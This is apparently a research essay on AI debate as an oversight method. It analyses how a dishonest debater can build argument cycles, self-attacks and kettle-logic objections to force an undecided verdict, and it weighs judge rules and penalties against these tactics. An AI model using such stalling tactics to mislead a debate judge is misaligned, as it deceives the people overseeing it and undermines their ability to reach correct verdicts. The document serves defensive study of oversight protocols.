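If the judge records only attacks on earlier statements, no cycle can form, so t is always either accepted or rejected. If Alice speaks last, though, t is usually rejected. In Graph 2, Bob says that a passport takes two weeks (c), and Alice then says it takes six (x). The judge records her attack on c because c came first, but not his attack on x, so x is accepted and t is rejected.

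Alice also wins Graphs 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. In Graph 1, the rule deletes her sentence's attack on itself but keeps its attack on t. In Graph 8, her claim about Alaska defeats Bob's claim about Bali only because she made it later. Bob wins Graphs 5 and 7. In Graph 5, the later of Alice's two statements about the landing time defeats the earlier one, which leaves Bob with either the shuttle or the taxis. In Graph 7, nothing attacks t.

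If Bob has another turn in Graph 2, he can repeat c. The repetition comes after x, so it defeats x and restores t. Alice can then repeat x, so the stalemate becomes a contest of repetition that the last speaker wins. In Graph 1, Bob can use the extra turn to point out that Alice's sentence discredits itself. Normally this adds nothing, because the graph already contains the self-attack, but here it counts as a new attack and defeats her sentence.

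*An action language-based formalisation of an abstract argumentation framework* (Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2024) also uses the order of speaking, but keeps all the attacks. Each new statement starts out accepted, and the method then updates every status step by step until nothing changes. In the first version, an isolated mutual attack always ends undecided. In the second, the method applies a new statement's effect on the others before checking that statement's own status. So if Alice says x last in Graph 2, x defeats c before c can count against it, and she wins. If Bob then repeats c, the method resets c to accepted, and he wins.

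Munro and colleagues proved that in the second version, every complete extension has an order of speaking that leads to it, and they observe that finding the right order could be a debating strategy. The order makes no difference in Graphs 1, 3 and 4, because the method always ends in a complete extension and the only one in each of those graphs is empty.

### Banning repetition

A ban on repetition would end the contest but also decide who loses. Argumentation theorists have studied this through games in which a proponent defends a claim, an opponent attacks it, and each move answers the one before. In the version in *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics* (Frtús, 2014), whoever makes the last move wins that line of play, and the proponent has to win every line.

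In *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, the proponent may not repeat a move, but the opponent may. Bob would lose Graph 2 under this rule. He plays t, Alice plays x, he plays c, she plays x again, and he has no move left. In the credulous game that Frtús describes, it is the opponent who may not repeat a move, so Alice can't play x again and Bob wins. He also wins Graphs 5, 7 and 8, but he still loses Graphs 1, 3, 4 and 6 because the proponent's moves may not attack one another. In Graph 3, for instance, his only answer to the forum's case against the guidebook is the blog, which attacks t.

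A ban on repeating arguments can favour one player even when it applies to both. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments in ordinary language, explains its results with the Grounded Discussion Game. Play stops once an argument has come up twice, and the opponent wins unless she has conceded the main claim. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the main claim is accepted under grounded semantics. The opponent therefore wins any stall that leaves the claim undecided.

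Debaters can also get around a ban on repetition by rewording their arguments. *A Parameterised Hierarchy* requires the proponent's replies to be minimal, so that nobody can disguise an old argument by adding irrelevant rules. A program can check minimality in formal logic. In ordinary language, a judge has to decide whether "six weeks" and "a month and a half of waiting" are the same argument. The judge may wrongly silence an honest debater who restates a point to correct the opponent's misrepresentation of it.

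### Letting the more credible statement win

The passport dispute has a right answer, and the order of speaking gives little evidence of what it is. Han and colleagues' method, Qlt-Arg, orders evidence by credibility, which is meant to be a better guide. They designed it for checking facts against documents found by a search.

1. A language model marks which pairs of documents contradict each other.
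2. Another model gives each document a credibility score.
3. In each contradictory pair, the document with the higher score attacks the other. A tie produces no attack.
4. Grounded semantics determines which documents to accept.
5. A language model reads all the documents, their scores and the list of accepted ones, then answers the question.

One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline said it had, but the article said vomiting had caused the tear. The article's text scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. The language model answered "yes" from the documents alone, but correctly answered "no" when given the scores and the list of accepted documents.

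Han and colleagues tested the method on three collections of factual questions, giving the model 5 or 10 documents. They also tried a filtered version, which uses Qlt-Arg only when the graph rejects at least one document. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Collection and documents | Documents alone | Qlt-Arg | Filtered Qlt-Arg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT, 5 | 76.92 | 79.05 | 77.09 |
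| CONFACT, 10 | 78.23 | 80.33 | 78.40 |
| AVeriTeC, 5 | 76.50 | 75.88 | 78.00 |
| AVeriTeC, 10 | 78.00 | 77.89 | 80.50 |
| DeepFact-Bench, 5 | 84.42 | 81.00 | 87.50 |
| DeepFact-Bench, 10 | 83.00 | 82.00 | 84.00 |

Without the filter, the method helped only on CONFACT. The filtered version did better than the documents alone in all six tests, but the researchers added the filter after analysing results from the same collections, so it may do worse on new ones. Conflicts were also rare. With 10 documents, the graph accepted every document for 73% of CONFACT questions and 93.5% of DeepFact-Bench questions.

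The benefit depended on showing the model the credibility scores. On CONFACT with 10 documents, accuracy was 78.52% with only the scores, 76.72% with only the list of accepted documents, and 78.23% with neither. On the debate collections, Qlt-Arg reached 75.39%, about one point more than asking a language model who won and three points less than the same researchers' numerical method.

If a judge applied this rule to every conflict in a debate, none of the eight graphs would contain a cycle, and the scores would decide the winner. Bob would even win Graph 6, where Alice had the better case, if t scored higher than both of her objections. A false claim from a respected source would defeat a true objection from an obscure one.

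The rule does less if the judge uses scores only to settle direct contradictions. *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, by Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, compares three ways to treat an attack by a less preferred argument on a more preferred one. The judge can ignore the attack, reverse it, or let it stand. Ignoring or reversing such attacks would break the ring in Graph 3 if the three sources had different scores, because at least one source must attack a more credible one. Letting the attacks stand would leave the ring intact.

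Ties are another problem. Suppose the two passport claims in Graph 2 have equal scores, so the judge records no attack between them but still records Alice's objection to t. Nothing then opposes her objection, so matching Bob's score is enough for her to win outright instead of getting an undecided verdict. Debaters trained under this rule would have a reason to make their claims sound more credible than they are. The experiments on retrieved documents didn't test for this.

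### Deleting self-attacking statements

If the judge deletes every statement that attacks itself, Bob wins Graphs 1 and 7, and Graph 8 goes back to a tie between Bali and Alaska. Graphs 2 to 6 don't change, because their cycles involve at least two statements. Alice can also replace the self-attacking remark in Graph 8 with a cycle of three statements.

In Graph 1, she can evade the rule more easily by saying "Nothing Bob says can be trusted", which no longer covers her own words. If the judge accepts this as an objection and Bob can't answer it, she wins outright. The deletion protects Bob only if the judge also demands a reason for such accusations. It can also hurt honest debaters, because it discards a witness's admission that he isn't credible, which should still count against the rest of his testimony.

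### Refusing statements that create cycles or kettle logic

Kampik proved that none of the eleven semantics he surveyed is vulnerable to kettle logic in a finite graph without cycles. A judge could therefore refuse any statement that would complete a cycle. This rule stops all eight moves, but Kampik concedes that it severely limits what people can argue about. Even if Alice knew that a passport takes six weeks, she couldn't contradict Bob's two-week figure. In Graph 8 she couldn't even state her own recommendation, because it conflicts with his.

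The ban also favours whoever speaks first. If Alice opened with her general remark about not trusting the passport office, the judge would have to refuse Bob's reply citing the audited figures, because the reply would complete a cycle.

A narrower rule from Kampik refuses only statements that produce kettle logic. To apply his test, the judge takes everything anyone has added since the start of the debate and looks for a consistent part that would also have defeated t. If the debate began with t alone, the test misses Graph 3. The blog's report about closed beaches (b) is such a part, because it would have defeated t without the guidebook (a), even though it leaves out Bob's answer. In Kampik's own example, the test does catch Graph 3 because a is there from the start.

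The judge should remove all of Alice's statements, not just those from her latest turn, because she could say b on one turn and c on the next. Leaving Bob's statements in place, the judge should then check whether any consistent selection of Alice's would have had the same effect. The next table uses this version of the test and gives the grounded verdict on t when Alice speaks last.

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
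|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | accepted | undecided |
| Attack only earlier statements | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Delete self-attackers | accepted | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | accepted | undecided |
| Refuse cycles | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
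| Refuse kettle logic | accepted | undecided | accepted | undecided | accepted | undecided | accepted | undecided |

The ban on kettle logic doesn't prevent Graph 4, because Alice's statements c and d are consistent with each other and would have defeated t outright if she hadn't quoted the blog earlier. Under preferred semantics, the ban would also block her reasonable but badly phrased point in Graph 6. Kampik finds the rule inelegant because it lets a supposedly rational semantics reach a conclusion and then prohibits the statement that led to it.

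He also suggests discarding some extensions instead of refusing statements. Under stage semantics, the extensions of Graph 3 are {a, t}, {c, t} and {b}. If the judge discards {b}, t belongs to both remaining extensions, and Bob wins. This can't help under grounded or preferred semantics, where no extension of Graph 3 contains t. It would also be unfair to Alice if the beaches really were closed, because the judge would discard the only extension that includes her report.

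### Allowing only the arguments a debater needs

Maher studied a standard that allows only minimal moves. A move is minimal if it achieves the player's aim and no smaller part of it would. He proved that for every move with superfluous arguments, there is a minimal move that never leads to a worse outcome for the player, so the standard does not seem to disadvantage honest players.

The reason is that a player who holds an argument back can still use it later, but playing it too early can do harm. In one of his examples, a player adds an unnecessary argument that defeats a reply she needs on her next turn. He rejects a stricter rule that players use as few arguments as possible, because one argument that answers two objections may be easier to refute than two separate answers.

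The standard doesn't stop Graph 3. If Alice aims to keep t from being accepted, neither b nor c is enough on its own, so playing both is a minimal move. The single statements in Graphs 1 and 2 are also minimal, as are the pairs in Graphs 4 and 5 under grounded semantics. Maher considered a further rule against arguments that damage a player's own case. It might catch more of these moves, but players can't always avoid such damage, and he left open whether the rule would be fair.

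His proof also assumes that the game continues until somebody can't move, but AI debates often have a fixed number of turns. Suppose Bob expects Alice to use the last statement of the debate to dispute the passport time, so he wants to cite the office's own page in advance. Because t is already accepted, the citation is superfluous and the standard forbids it. By the time he needs it, he has no turn left. The standard can therefore hurt an honest debater who speaks second to last.

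### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Cross-examination is a rule for AI debate that makes contradictions easier to expose. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which hasn't seen what came after, and quote its answers to the judge.

For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, which counts 5 twice. Whichever range the opponent disputes, the debater can say that it includes 5. An earlier copy of the debater has to say what "between" means without knowing which range the opponent will dispute.

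In Graph 5, Bob could ask several copies of Alice when the user will land. If they all say "at night", she is committed to one of her two statements, and one isn't enough to threaten t. If they disagree, he can show the judge the contradiction. That alone doesn't change the verdict, because the graph already includes the attacks between her statements, so the protocol must also require her to withdraw one. Bob then wins Graphs 3 and 5 whichever she withdraws.

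In Graph 4, by contrast, making Alice consistent turns an undecided verdict into a win for her if she may choose which statement to withdraw. She has quoted the blog's claim that the forum is full of fake posts (b), then used forum posts against Bob's guidebook (d). She will withdraw b. Nothing then defeats the forum posts, so they discredit the guidebook and t is rejected. Requiring her to withdraw the later statement would prevent this, but it would also stop honest debaters from correcting their mistakes.

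Cross-examination can't prevent Graph 2, because Alice consistently says that a passport takes six weeks. In Graph 6, withdrawing one objection still leaves t undecided under grounded semantics. Honest debaters can also be penalised if their copies give different answers to a confusing question, or if a debater has changed its mind for a good reason since the earlier copy was made.

### Deciding who is to blame

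A penalty needs a rule about whom to punish, which is hard to write because several people can contribute to one cycle. In Graph 3, Bob supplied the guidebook's warning about the blog, and the cycle would not exist without it.

Suppose the judge penalises whoever completes the cycle. In the order given earlier, that is Alice. But she could cite the blog and the forum first, leaving Bob to answer with the guidebook. His honest reply would then complete the cycle, and the judge would penalise him instead. In Graph 2, the judge would penalise whoever gave the second passport time, regardless of which time was correct.

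Penalising debaters who contradict themselves avoids blaming Bob for the guidebook. It catches Alice in every graph except Graph 2, including Graph 4, where her quotation from the blog conflicts with her use of the forum. But it also penalises her in Graph 6, and would penalise Bob for answering one objection with a trip in the rainy season and another with a trip in the dry season. Answers like these may be a real contradiction, but the debater may also just be listing alternatives.

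A rule against self-contradiction also fails when two speakers build the cycle together. In an example from Kampik, one agent contributes b and another contributes c. They appear to disagree, and neither is inconsistent, but together they create the cycle that defeats t. This could happen in a debate between teams or in a panel of several models. The judge could treat a team's statements as one debater's, but only if the judge knows who is on the team. Maher shows that stricter rules can't always reveal secret cooperation. In one of his games, a player has two legitimate moves, one of which lets the opponent win, and any rule that forbade the losing move would interfere with honest play.

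A third possibility is to penalise a debater only if no consistent subset of their statements would have had the same effect. Under grounded semantics, this penalty applies in Graphs 1, 3 and 5. It does not apply in Graph 2, where Alice makes only one claim, or in Graph 6, where either of her objections alone would leave t undecided. Under preferred semantics, it would apply in Graph 6, because she needs both objections to get t rejected.

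The judge could reduce that unfairness by letting the accused debater restate the case consistently before imposing a penalty. In Graph 6, Alice could say that rain is a problem in January and crowds are a problem in July, so t fails in either month. She can't do the same in Graph 5, because the user always has one way to reach the hotel. A chance to restate separates the two cases, though it makes the debate longer. Neither the penalty nor the restatement helps with Graph 2, where the judge needs evidence about passports more than a rule about blame.

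### How large the penalty should be

Suppose Alice pays a penalty f whenever Bob or the judge breaks her cycle. As before, her ordinary argument wins with probability p, and her cycle survives with probability q and then pays v. The cycle is now worth qv − (1 − q)f, so she prefers the ordinary argument when

f > (qv − p) / (1 − q).

With p = 0.1, q = 0.4 and v = 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17 of a win. If she can argue normally first and add a cycle only after that fails, she no longer gives anything up by trying it, so the penalty must exceed qv/(1 − q), or about 0.33. The required penalty rises quickly as cycles become harder to break. If q were 0.8, even the lower threshold would be 1.5 times the value of winning the debate.

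No penalty would be needed if Alice gained nothing by stalling. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) describes a game like the symmetric one discussed earlier, in which the opponent has to prove the opposite thesis. But this requirement, like other rules that favour one side when t is undecided, protects a dishonest defender as well as an honest one.

The designer also has to decide whether Bob receives what Alice loses as a penalty. If he does, the debate stays zero-sum, but he gains by provoking cycles or making false accusations. If nobody receives it, Bob has less reason to accuse Alice unfairly, but the debate is no longer zero-sum.

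Suppose dishonest debaters attempt 300 cycles across 1,000 debates, and the judge catches the 60% that fail, which is 180. If one accusation in ten is false, the judge also wrongly accuses 20 honest debaters, who lose 3.4 points in total at a penalty of 0.17 each. With the earlier numbers, an honest opponent loses an average of 0.1 points per attempted cycle, so 300 attempts take away 30 points. On these invented figures, the penalty is clearly worthwhile if it stops most of the cycles.

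If the penalty worked perfectly, the 180 correct accusations would disappear and the 20 false ones would remain, so the share of false accusations would rise from one in ten to all of them. Honest debaters would still lose 3.4 points in total. They could lose much more if the judge also deleted the accused statements, since one deleted objection can decide a debate. A designer who doesn't trust the accusations should therefore reduce the accused debater's reward without changing the graph.

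Accusations based on general behaviour might be wrong more often. Kontarinis and Toni, in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, simulated 100,000 debates with 12 participants each. They flagged participants as likely liars if they contributed more often than average, pushed the result more consistently in one direction, and said things that fitted none of the known viewpoints well. Of 237,237 flags, 31% were false, and the method missed 59% of those who lied more than average. At that error rate, a penalty of 0.17 would make honest participants lose an average of about 0.05 per accusation.

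Their debates were all trees, so nobody could build a cycle. The warning signs would also be less useful in a debate between two models, where both debaters speak on every turn and each is supposed to argue for one side. A debater can also stall without lying, as Alice does in Graph 2 if she believes that a passport takes six weeks.
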